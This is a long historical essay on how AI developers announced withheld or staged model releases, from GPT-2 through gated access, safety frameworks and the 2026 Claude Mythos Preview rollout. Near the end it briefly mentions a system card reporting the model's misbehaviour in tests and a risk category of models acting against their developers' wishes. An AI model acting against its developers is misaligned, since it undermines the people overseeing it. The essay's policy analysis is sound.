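Critics readily accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane explains that many academics already thought company laboratories took too much credit for shared progress, and they read OpenAI's warning as another bid for credit. OpenAI was also moving away from nonprofit status and raising capital that year. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, joked that every new human can also generate fake news, and asked whether we should stop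 making babies.

OpenAI's staff gave Shevlane a different account. One senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people urging OpenAI in 2018 not to release the model before the American midterm elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed at how good the model had become. These recollections come from people with a stake in the matter, but Cameron also volunteered the less flattering detail that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model partly as "a symbolic thing". In January 2019, after Google researchers mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use of their own model, OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did. The critics were therefore right that OpenAI wanted attention, but it is much less clear whether it wanted attention in order to make money.

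Other researchers objected that the press had seen the model before they had. Matt Gardner, who works on language models, complained on Twitter that journalists had access to the large model but no researchers he knew of did. The EFF, a digital rights group, made the same complaint and added that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment. One researcher in Shevlane's collection thought OpenAI had made the right decision but had explained it badly and to the wrong audience.

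I don't think OpenAI had a good answer to this.

 

OpenAI gave reporters access under embargo, which let them describe the model's prose. It could also have given a few researchers access under the same embargo, with little downside, and they could have tested the model's limits.

The complaint that GPT-2 was no great advance depended partly on which test people looked at. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against a previous best of 18.3, and one critic asked sarcastically whether a 0.8 improvement made it dangerous. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to a harder test in which a model has to follow a long passage to predict a word. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on it, compared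 with a previous best of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2.

Both comparisons are accurate, and the critics were right that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of OpenAI's earlier model. But a model can be a modest scientific advance and still write far better than the public expects. Howard reported that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned.

The last common objection to withholding the model was that others could copy it. Howard estimated that training it in a month would take 80 graphics processors, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. The total would be roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected withholding the model to allow at least a couple of months for preparation. But it would shut out small organisations without stopping a foreign government, which he thought was the most likely serious abuser. He concluded that he did not know whether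 OpenAI should release the model.

Hugh Zhang, also of Stanford, argued with more certainty for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Secrecy may be the only protection against destructive technologies, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Zhang wanted OpenAI to at least commit to a release date. Zelikman replied that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people rely on written and spoken language for almost everything they tell each other. Many short, varied comments could also make an opinion look popular, even if no single comment would fool a careful reader.

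The EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security profession's older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI had no vendor to notify, no fix to wait for and no publication date. The EFF was right to object, and the term probably did harm, since security researchers would have expected a procedure that OpenAI did not have.

### The case for practising early

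The best defence of OpenAI held whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Zelikman argued that researchers should work out their expectations on low-stakes examples before they faced harder ones. Cameron similarly told Shevlane that if publication norms did not start changing while the idea still seemed like a joke, nobody would be ready in five years, when it would matter.

However, a laboratory loses credibility when the public mistakes a rehearsal for an emergency. Shevlane quotes an AI researcher who compared overstating AI's abilities to running up credit card debt with the public's trust. A laboratory that openly calls its decision a rehearsal loses little credibility if the danger never appears, but it also gives other laboratories less reason to join in. OpenAI tried to present its decision as both a rehearsal and a warning, and most readers noticed only the warning.

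CSET recalled that policy specialists' reactions were largely positive, even though they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. They were considering the precedent of restricting a release, while most of the machine-learning researchers who objected focused on the model itself.

### Replications and private conversations

OpenAI's restriction could work only if people able to copy GPT-2 chose not to publish their copies. OpenAI did much of its work on this in private, and Shevlane is the best source for it.

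Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, spent around 200 hours on a copy of GPT-2. Google, which wanted people to build large models on its own chips, gave him free computing that he valued at about $43,000. Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's warning also helped to attract him, though it should have deterred people like him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that copying something scary was much cooler than copying something ordinary.

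In June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish his model unless somebody changed his mind, and emailed OpenAI. By the next day he was on a call with Clark and two of the GPT-2 paper's authors. Clark was patient and gave him more detail about misuse than OpenAI's post had, including Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. This moved Leahy somewhat, but he still meant to publish.

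Then Leahy spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for laboratories to be able to take their time over a worrying model without others rushing to undercut them. OpenAI had given this as its second reason in the announcement, and the first had not persuaded him. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. It turned out to be weaker than the original. He already admired the institute, so others might not have reacted the same way.

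In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI was wrong to keep its model from researchers. He sent Grover's weights to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. At first he held the largest version back from the public, partly to avoid annoying colleagues who thought such models were dangerous. His team did not talk to OpenAI before announcing Grover.

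On 20 August, OpenAI published its six-month report. Its first finding was that coordination is "difficult, but possible". OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. OpenAI admitted these conversations were awkward because they involved proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size copy. They had wanted to study GPT-2 itself but did not have access. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 paper's authors for technical advice and received no reply, although OpenAI had talked to Leahy within a day of his email. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned. Like Leahy, they used free computing from Google. After the attention Leahy had attracted, Google staff asked them to release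 the model quietly.

In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL. It had not contacted OpenAI's policy team either, but it wrote that experts at Partnership on AI had reviewed the release beforehand. Partnership on AI's staff had in fact supplied a list of questions and made no recommendation, and they had to ask Salesforce to make clearer that the organisation's partners had taken no part. The staff had also signed non-disclosure agreements, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential. Outsiders therefore learned that a review had taken place but not what it had found.

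Other companies held back larger models. Hugging Face and AI21 said publicly that they would not release theirs before OpenAI did, though AI21 thought OpenAI overrated the danger. In August the chipmaker NVIDIA described a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the training code but withheld the weights. Cameron thought NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press and said that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by making enough noise for long enough. Cameron was an OpenAI employee giving OpenAI credit, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several similar decisions at larger companies. But it is plausible that a company with a public relations department would worry more about bad press than a student would.

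In March 2019, OpenAI and Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether companies should check their research for possible misuse before publishing it. The guests did not agree, but one industry leader left wanting to explore adding such a check. Partnership on AI later drafted norms.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. Without it, a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2 about four to seven months earlier. He thinks wider access for researchers would have strengthened the staged release, since both Grover and the Brown copy came from people who could not get the access they wanted.

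### What OpenAI found out about misuse and readers

OpenAI's staff and partners used the delay to look for evidence of the danger they had warned about. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, who seemed to know little about machine learning, but nobody writing code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. They believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted it, which would mean the warning had brought the idea to people who might act on it.

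Monitoring public forums could not reveal everyone, because governments and sophisticated criminals do not usually plan there. The report mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The Middlebury researchers also showed that misuse was feasible by training GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies, after which it produced prose broadly consistent with each.

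Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested how readers judged the model's writing. They had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, generated 20 versions with each of three model sizes, and picked the most readable three or four. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. (In August, OpenAI had reported 72% for GPT-2's text in one group of readers and 83% for the real thing.)

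Picking the best samples makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study that used an automated process instead. Increasing the model's size from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters improved credibility less than the previous increase had. Readers who noticed errors or missing sources often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. If the main danger was that readers would find the text credible, most of that danger was already present in the model OpenAI released in August, three months before the release that made headlines. But readers can find a story credible in a survey without changing their minds, and these studies did not measure whether they did.

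OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but this was a weaker safeguard than it sounded. If one post in 100 were machine-written and the detector erred 5% of the time in both directions, it would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495. More than four in five flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI had written in August that a working detection system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

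### How much one case can establish

By November 2019, the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not visibly arrived. Its absence does little to show whether the delay was necessary, because it has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as critics argued, the delay and publicity may have given people time to prepare, or capable abusers may have been working out of sight. The full-size copy from Brown had also been public for less than three months, which left little time to build a working disinformation operation.

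The evidence about wording is firmer than the evidence about consequences, because both the announcement and the headlines survive. OpenAI placed its doubts near the end of a long post, and much of the press left them out. Forum users, Leahy and several companies all reacted to the attention, but their reactions differed too much to show whether OpenAI should have made the announcement less prominent.

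It is also impossible to tell from GPT-2 whether a better announcement would have earned more trust. That would require comparing it with a second laboratory that made the same decision about a similar model at about the same time, but briefed researchers first and began its announcement with what it was unsure of. Grover is the closest case, since its developers also withheld their largest model but gave it to researchers who asked. However, they were mostly academics with nothing to sell, and they made their announcement three months later, to people who had already debated GPT-2.

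## Shared norms, gated access and published thresholds, 2019 to 2025

While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, other researchers proposed what the next laboratory with a worrying model should do and say. Most of these proposals date from 2019 to 2021, and conferences adopted some of them. But letting people use a model without giving them a copy, the practice that did most to calm the argument over releases, spread through a commercial product.

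### More choices than release or secrecy

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, wrote about systems that generate or alter audio, video, images and text. They thought treating release as a yes-or-no question polarised the debate, so they divided the question into what to release, when, and to whom. For example, a laboratory with a voice-cloning system could publish its paper at once, withhold the trained model until an announced date, and then share the model only with people it has vetted.

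A laboratory also has to decide how much to say about harmful uses. Ovadya and Whittlestone called research an "attention hazard" if it draws people to a harmful idea they might not have had, such as using a cloned voice in a phone scam. Laboratories can reduce this hazard by being careful about what they tell journalists. Software that anyone can use for harm without modifying it is a "product hazard", and may call for more publicity. Telephone companies, for example, may not pay to stop callers from faking their numbers until the public is worried.

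They also explained why seeing no misuse so far proves little. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Once someone makes a harmful capability that easy to use, it is very hard to take access away. So a developer that reports seeing no misuse should also say how much skill and money misuse would still take.

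Restriction could also do harm, in their account. It could concentrate power in a few research groups and cause public confusion "or even panic" by making advances seem more threatening than they are. It might also fail, because two harmless papers can combine into something harmful, progress can be too gradual for anyone to say where the danger starts, and a group can gain by breaking an agreement.

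In October 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suggested in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that the public might be less confused and less suspicious if laboratories coordinated how they announced restrictions and delays. They gave the idea one sentence and no evidence. They did not say who should coordinate with whom, or whether laboratories should share their wording, their timing or the procedure behind the decision. They most likely meant the procedure, because they had just argued that established processes and institutions would make such decisions legitimate and stop laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

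The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called that excuse the "pretext problem". *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) argued that researchers can explain what a system does and why they are withholding it without sharing everything. Others can then weigh the reasons and publicly criticise those that don't "pass the laugh test". This would expose absurd excuses but do much less to test a reasonable-sounding fear about a model that no outsider can examine, which was the harder case with GPT-2.

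### What the Partnership on AI asked for

In March 2019, OpenAI and Partnership on AI held a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary company deciding whether to publish a breakthrough, such as a system that finds software flaws automatically. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported a survey of 20 AI researchers, which they acknowledged was unscientific. Some researchers thought openness was nearly always best, others favoured a review before publication, and a third group preferred sharing among trusted colleagues. But the researchers agreed that if the field was going to restrict research at all, organisations should follow a common standard instead of each designing its own. Several dinner guests warned that news leaks can force an organisation to decide about publication before it is ready.

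Partnership on AI then consulted more widely, including at two public workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2020. In its own proposals, published that September as *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the institute warned that strict rules could create a "black market" for rejected research, which would escape normal criticism. The institute thought this unlikely because researchers need respectable publications to advance their careers. The argument is weaker for a company, which can publish on its own website and lose little.

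The consultation led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations. The paper called the eventual effects of research on society "downstream consequences".

| Whom it addressed | What it asked them to do | What had come of it by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Report a paper's contribution, likely consequences and computing use | Large conferences ask for much of this in checklists |
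| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | Left to each laboratory |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project | Some companies do so under safety frameworks, mostly for their strongest models |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify risks | Left to each organisation, though NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward candour |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences | Adopted in part |
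| Conferences and journals | Review risky papers separately | Adopted at NeurIPS and ICML |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences. What they adopted cannot be attributed entirely to the white paper. NeurIPS had already required a statement of broader impact in 2020, and it announced its checklist about six weeks before the white paper came out. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), the conference stopped requiring the impact statement in 2021 but still encouraged one, and it introduced ethics reviews that could lead to rejection.

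In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. Ethics reviewers advise and cannot reject a paper themselves, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS also tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code but is more lenient about general-purpose methods, since authors need not address speculative uses comprehensively. That exemption could cover much of the research behind large language models.

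The white paper gave researchers and conferences much more advice about assessing risk than about explaining a restriction to the public. It did urge research leaders to describe their review process openly, if possible. It also warned that criminals could use a published list of possible misuses as a "roadmap", and suggested that authors could show reviewers the full list and publish a redacted one. It acknowledged that outsiders find it difficult to tell a legitimate worry from a company's wish to protect its technology. For the related problem of corporate influence, it suggested that authors could disclose their funding and any edits their employer had made, though it was unclear how this would be enforced.

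On its website, Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* project recommended communicating carefully and sharing aspects of the work with "trusted media". OpenAI had tried roughly this in February 2019, when it briefed selected journalists under embargo, but its doubts still did not appear in the headlines. The website also suggested that researchers who feared losing credit during a delay could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. They could later use the hash to prove that they had written the paper by then without having revealed its contents, but not to show that the withheld result was correct or dangerous.

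Conferences have become slightly more open about their reviews. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that a major language-technology conference would publish authors' completed checklists with their papers, so readers can see what authors said about possible impacts. NeurIPS discloses less. Its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) explained that it does not publicly label the papers it sends for ethics review, and that authors choose whether to publish the review if their paper is accepted. This protects people whose work may turn out to be harmless, but it also means that a reader who hears of a restricted model usually cannot look up how reviewers handled a similar one.

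### Nobody to notify

Coordinated disclosure depends on having somebody to notify, and the proposals of 2019 to 2021 did not settle whom to tell about an AI capability that nobody can fix.

For fake video, Partnership on AI considered sharing information with researchers who work on detecting it. But anyone can claim to be such a researcher, checking the claims takes work, and people who are turned away may complain of gatekeeping. Rowan Zellers had run into the first two problems when he looked up the names of people who asked for Grover. Ovadya and Whittlestone called such checks "error-prone ad-hoc Googling" and wanted funding for a shared vetting system. In one version, a person or organisation that passed a single audit would get access to all material at a given safety level.

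Another question was whether notice would help defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, but AI researchers cannot assume the same about their own work. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway.

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 and early 2024, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release. This gave developers an official body to inform, but it still left out the banks, schools and telephone companies that might have to change their practices.

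### GPT-3 and the waiting list

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. In June it invited people to apply for access through an interface. Approved customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, while OpenAI kept the weights. Partnership on AI had listed this kind of interface among its release options because it lets the developer limit how much anyone uses the model.

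In its announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. It gave the commercial reason first. Critics had accused OpenAI in 2019 of hiding its self-interest behind a safety warning, but that accusation was hard to repeat now that the company had openly said it wanted revenue.

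Gated access also gave journalists something else to write about. The restriction was now a waiting list, which is familiar and rarely makes front-page news. The weights were still withheld from everyone who wanted to study them, but outsiders could now try the model, find its mistakes and publish examples. The Guardian, which had spread the phrase "too dangerous to release" in 2019, published an essay in September 2020 that GPT-3 had written and the newspaper's staff had edited.

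Gated access to GPT-3 did not satisfy everyone. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021 and credited improved safeguards. It could widen access gradually because it had not published the weights.

Open registration with monitoring has since replaced the waiting list for most models. Developers now tend to restrict particular uses or ask for proof of identity, and they sometimes limit their most powerful models to approved users.

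### Galactica, withdrawn after three days

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on about 48 million papers, textbooks, encyclopaedia articles and other documents, and advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Anyone could try it in an online demonstration. People quickly got it to write fluent nonsense in the style of a scientific article, sometimes with invented references. Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

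In its public statement, the team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". It did not say what had gone wrong or what would have to change before the demo could return. The closest thing to an explanation came from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who sarcastically blamed users on Twitter, complaining that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

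Meta said in its statement that the models were still available to researchers, a fact many accounts left out. Anyone who read only MIT Technology Review's headline, that the model had "survived only three days online", could easily think Meta had withdrawn Galactica altogether. Meta had closed the easy way to use it but left the weights available. That was defensible if Meta worried that casual users would mistake the output for science, but Meta never gave that reason.

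OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. ChatGPT also made up facts, but OpenAI called it a research preview and warned in the announcement that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. Meta had published warnings about Galactica too, but alongside much bigger promises. The comparison suggests that Meta made Galactica harder to withdraw by promising scientists a tool they could use for their work, though the two products differed in too many other ways to show that OpenAI's modest claims protected ChatGPT.

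### Two voice systems

Meta was much more explicit seven months later, in June 2023, when it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. It said that it would not release the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published a research paper and audio samples, and described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

This explanation came with the announcement and was short and easy to report accurately. However, Meta did not say what would make release acceptable. It also published the method in some detail, so a well-equipped group could have tried to rebuild the system. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, Meta addressed the product hazard but left much of the remaining hazard in place.

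In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it widely. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. A small group of partners had been testing it with other voices. They had agreed not to imitate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voices were artificial. OpenAI said it would use the tests and a public discussion to decide "whether and how" to offer the technology widely.

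OpenAI also used the announcement to warn banks, urging them to phase out voice recognition as a way of getting into accounts. This partly answered the question of whom to tell, since banks could act on the warning even though they could not fix voice cloning itself. Dropping voice recognition would make customers safer whichever company's system a thief used, which mattered because other companies, including ElevenLabs, were already selling voice cloning to the public.

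The announcement was weaker on timing. OpenAI had set no date and no test for Voice Engine to pass, and a year later it had still not released the system widely. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had found the risks too great, lost interest in the product or simply not decided. An easy remedy, already suggested on Partnership on AI's website, is to announce a date for reconsidering the decision. OpenAI would then have had to say something on that date, even if only that nothing had changed.

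### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI told the public about the delay to GPT-4 only after it was over. It released the model on 14 March 2023 and explained that it had spent the previous months testing it and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Because OpenAI had not promised GPT-4 by an earlier date, the delay did not disappoint customers or prompt headlines about a dangerous secret model. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its Bing search engine had been using GPT-4, so some people had been talking to it for weeks without knowing.

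OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 shows that the company considered publicity a risk in itself. OpenAI worried that the launch would make competitors hurry and cut corners, and it asked expert forecasters what would reduce this effect. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would help, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that a quiet announcement may not achieve much when people can easily try a striking new ability, as ChatGPT's recent release had suggested.

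OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report it published at the launch, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Naming both reasons was honest, but because OpenAI gave them in one sentence, readers could not tell how much each had counted. Partnership on AI had described this difficulty two years earlier. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

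A retrospective account avoids alarm and can include results that the company did not have when the delay began. But outsiders cannot question the decision while it still matters. They also hear only about delays that ended in a release, unless a company chooses to publish a system card for a model it tested for months and then abandoned.

### Deciding on the rule first

In all of these cases the developer made a judgement and then explained it. Under a safety framework, the developer publishes its rule first and later reports how a model did against it.

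The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a simple scoring system for conference papers in 2020. Reviewers would score the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by a weight for the severity of the harm, and add the results. For example, if impersonation has a weight of 6 and a reviewer gives it a likelihood of 4, while theft of private data has a weight of 5 and a likelihood of 2, that reviewer's total is 24 plus 10, or 34. The conference would average the reviewers' totals, and a paper above a preset limit would face rejection, further review or stricter conditions. The large conferences did not adopt this system and still rely on reviewers to flag papers.

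AI companies adopted thresholds later and applied them to models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. California and the European Union have since legally required the largest developers to follow this practice.

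A company that says only "We think this model is too dangerous" can be accused of seeking attention. If it can say that the model met a threshold its policy set a year earlier, readers can check whether the policy contained that threshold, whether the reported result meets it, and whether the company did what the policy requires. They still have to trust the company about the result, but it is harder for a company to invent a danger for publicity when it has already published its definition of danger.

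A framework also makes an ordinary release more informative, since a launch without extra safeguards would otherwise imply very little. When a company with a framework launches a model this way, it implies that the model did not reach the threshold, and critics can ask to see the tests.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used its policy in this way on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. One set made the model's weights harder to steal, and the other was meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not delay the model or limit who could use it, and it told customers that the model would refuse questions only on a very narrow range of topics.

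Applying the rule still required judgement. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with help from Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic judged this result too close to its level of concern to dismiss, and readers could see that the decision depended on that judgement.

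The announcement led to some alarming headlines about bioweapons, but readers could also find the policy, the test results and a separate report on the safeguards. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower standard, which made it less plausible that the company was attaching a warning to everything it sold.

The weak point was that Anthropic had amended its policy eight days before the launch to narrow the kinds of insider that Level 3 security had to stop. The change may well have been reasonable, since it is very hard to protect weights from employees who need them for their work. But a company that adjusts a standard just before having to meet it loses much of the benefit of having written it down. Readers must again decide whether they trust the company, and they may also feel misled. Anthropic recorded the amendment in the policy's list of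 changes, where only a determined reader would look, and did not feature it in the launch announcement.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's two delays in the summer of 2025 show how a developer might explain a delay that no rule requires. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would release a model with downloadable weights, its first such language model since GPT-2. On 10 June he postponed it until later in the summer, writing that his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take.

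Altman gave a good reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Crootof had made the same point about research in 2019. But Altman did not say which areas worried OpenAI, what result would allow a release, or whether the Preparedness Framework required the tests. He had also attributed the previous delay to a research success. There is no good evidence that OpenAI was buying time to compete, though the timing could raise that suspicion, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the same day as the second postponement.

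OpenAI answered most of these questions when it released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. To imitate an attacker, its researchers had trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They reported that even then it did not reach the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also asked outside experts to review its method and had adopted some of their suggestions. This was better evidence than most developers had offered for an open-weight release, and it tied the decision to a published threshold.

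OpenAI published the standard and the passing result together, 25 days after it postponed the release. It could not have reported the result in July, but it could have described the test. Altman's post could have said in one sentence that OpenAI would release the model if a deliberately harmful version stayed below "High". Readers would then have known what OpenAI was waiting for, and in August they could have compared the result with the promise.

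### When companies rewrite the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened the conditions under which they would hold back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The new version dropped the commitment to pause, whatever competitors did, if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced regular published reports on risk.

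There are serious reasons for such changes. The first frameworks set thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and some of the tests were poor measures of danger. A company that stops alone may also just let a less careful one take the lead. But outsiders had treated the original promises as evidence because keeping a promise could hurt a company's business. If the company can remove the promise when that happens, the promise was weaker evidence than it seemed.

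A company that changes a threshold can limit the damage by announcing the change well before any model depends on it, publishing the old and new wording side by side, and saying whether its current models would have passed under the old wording. The last step is the most useful to a sceptical reader because it shows whether the company moved the threshold to let a particular model through.

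## Claude Mythos Preview and limited access, spring and summer 2026

In April 2026, two months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic held back its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, even though its policy did not require it to. Mythos was a general-purpose language model, but it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are working attacks on those flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a similar model. The public first heard about Mythos by accident, but Anthropic published far more evidence for its decision than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

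### The leak in March

On 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog were open to anyone. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and Anthropic blamed "human error". That evening, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted one of the files, a draft announcement of Mythos.

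In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give defenders a head start. It added that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, so Anthropic seems to have settled on its warning before choosing the name.

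A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed, called it "a step change" and said the company was being deliberate about how to release it. The spokesperson also described testing with a few early customers as standard practice across the industry, although the plan in Anthropic's draft was quite unusual. For the next 12 days, the public had no test results to help them judge between the alarming draft and the reassuring comment.

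This lack of information did less damage than it might have because the reasons Anthropic eventually gave matched those in the draft. The draft shows that Anthropic had not made up the security explanation after the leak, though as promotional writing it doesn't reveal what staff thought in private.

The leak did more harm to Anthropic's reputation for competence. Five days later, the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Anthropic had now exposed its own files twice in a week, shortly before asking people to trust it with a model that could break into other people's systems.

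### The announcement of 7 April

Anthropic published three main documents on the same day. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the one for general readers, announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

Selected organisations could use the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

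The second document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, was the first the company had published for a model it was not making generally available. This was an improvement, because outsiders usually learn very little about restricted models. The card covered the model's abilities and its misbehaviour in tests. Anthropic also reported that, for the first time, it had reviewed a model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

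Anthropic explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company had assessed four dangers under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' wishes, and automated research. It judged the catastrophic risk from all four to be low. These did not include attacks on software, for which the policy had no threshold. Anthropic was right not to ignore that danger, but readers had no rule written beforehand to compare the decision with, and Anthropic could reverse the decision without breaking one.

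Another criticism of how Anthropic applied the policy concerns timing. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of Mythos's risks because the model was much more capable than its predecessors, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of publishing it late. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so whether the discussion was late depends largely on when giving a model to partners counts as releasing it.

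### Evidence shown and withheld

Most of the technical evidence was in the third document, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It included examples that outsiders could check, because the maintainers had already fixed the software. One was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

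Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by having both try to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. This is probably the clearest result Anthropic published, but the company did not include it in the text of the general announcement.

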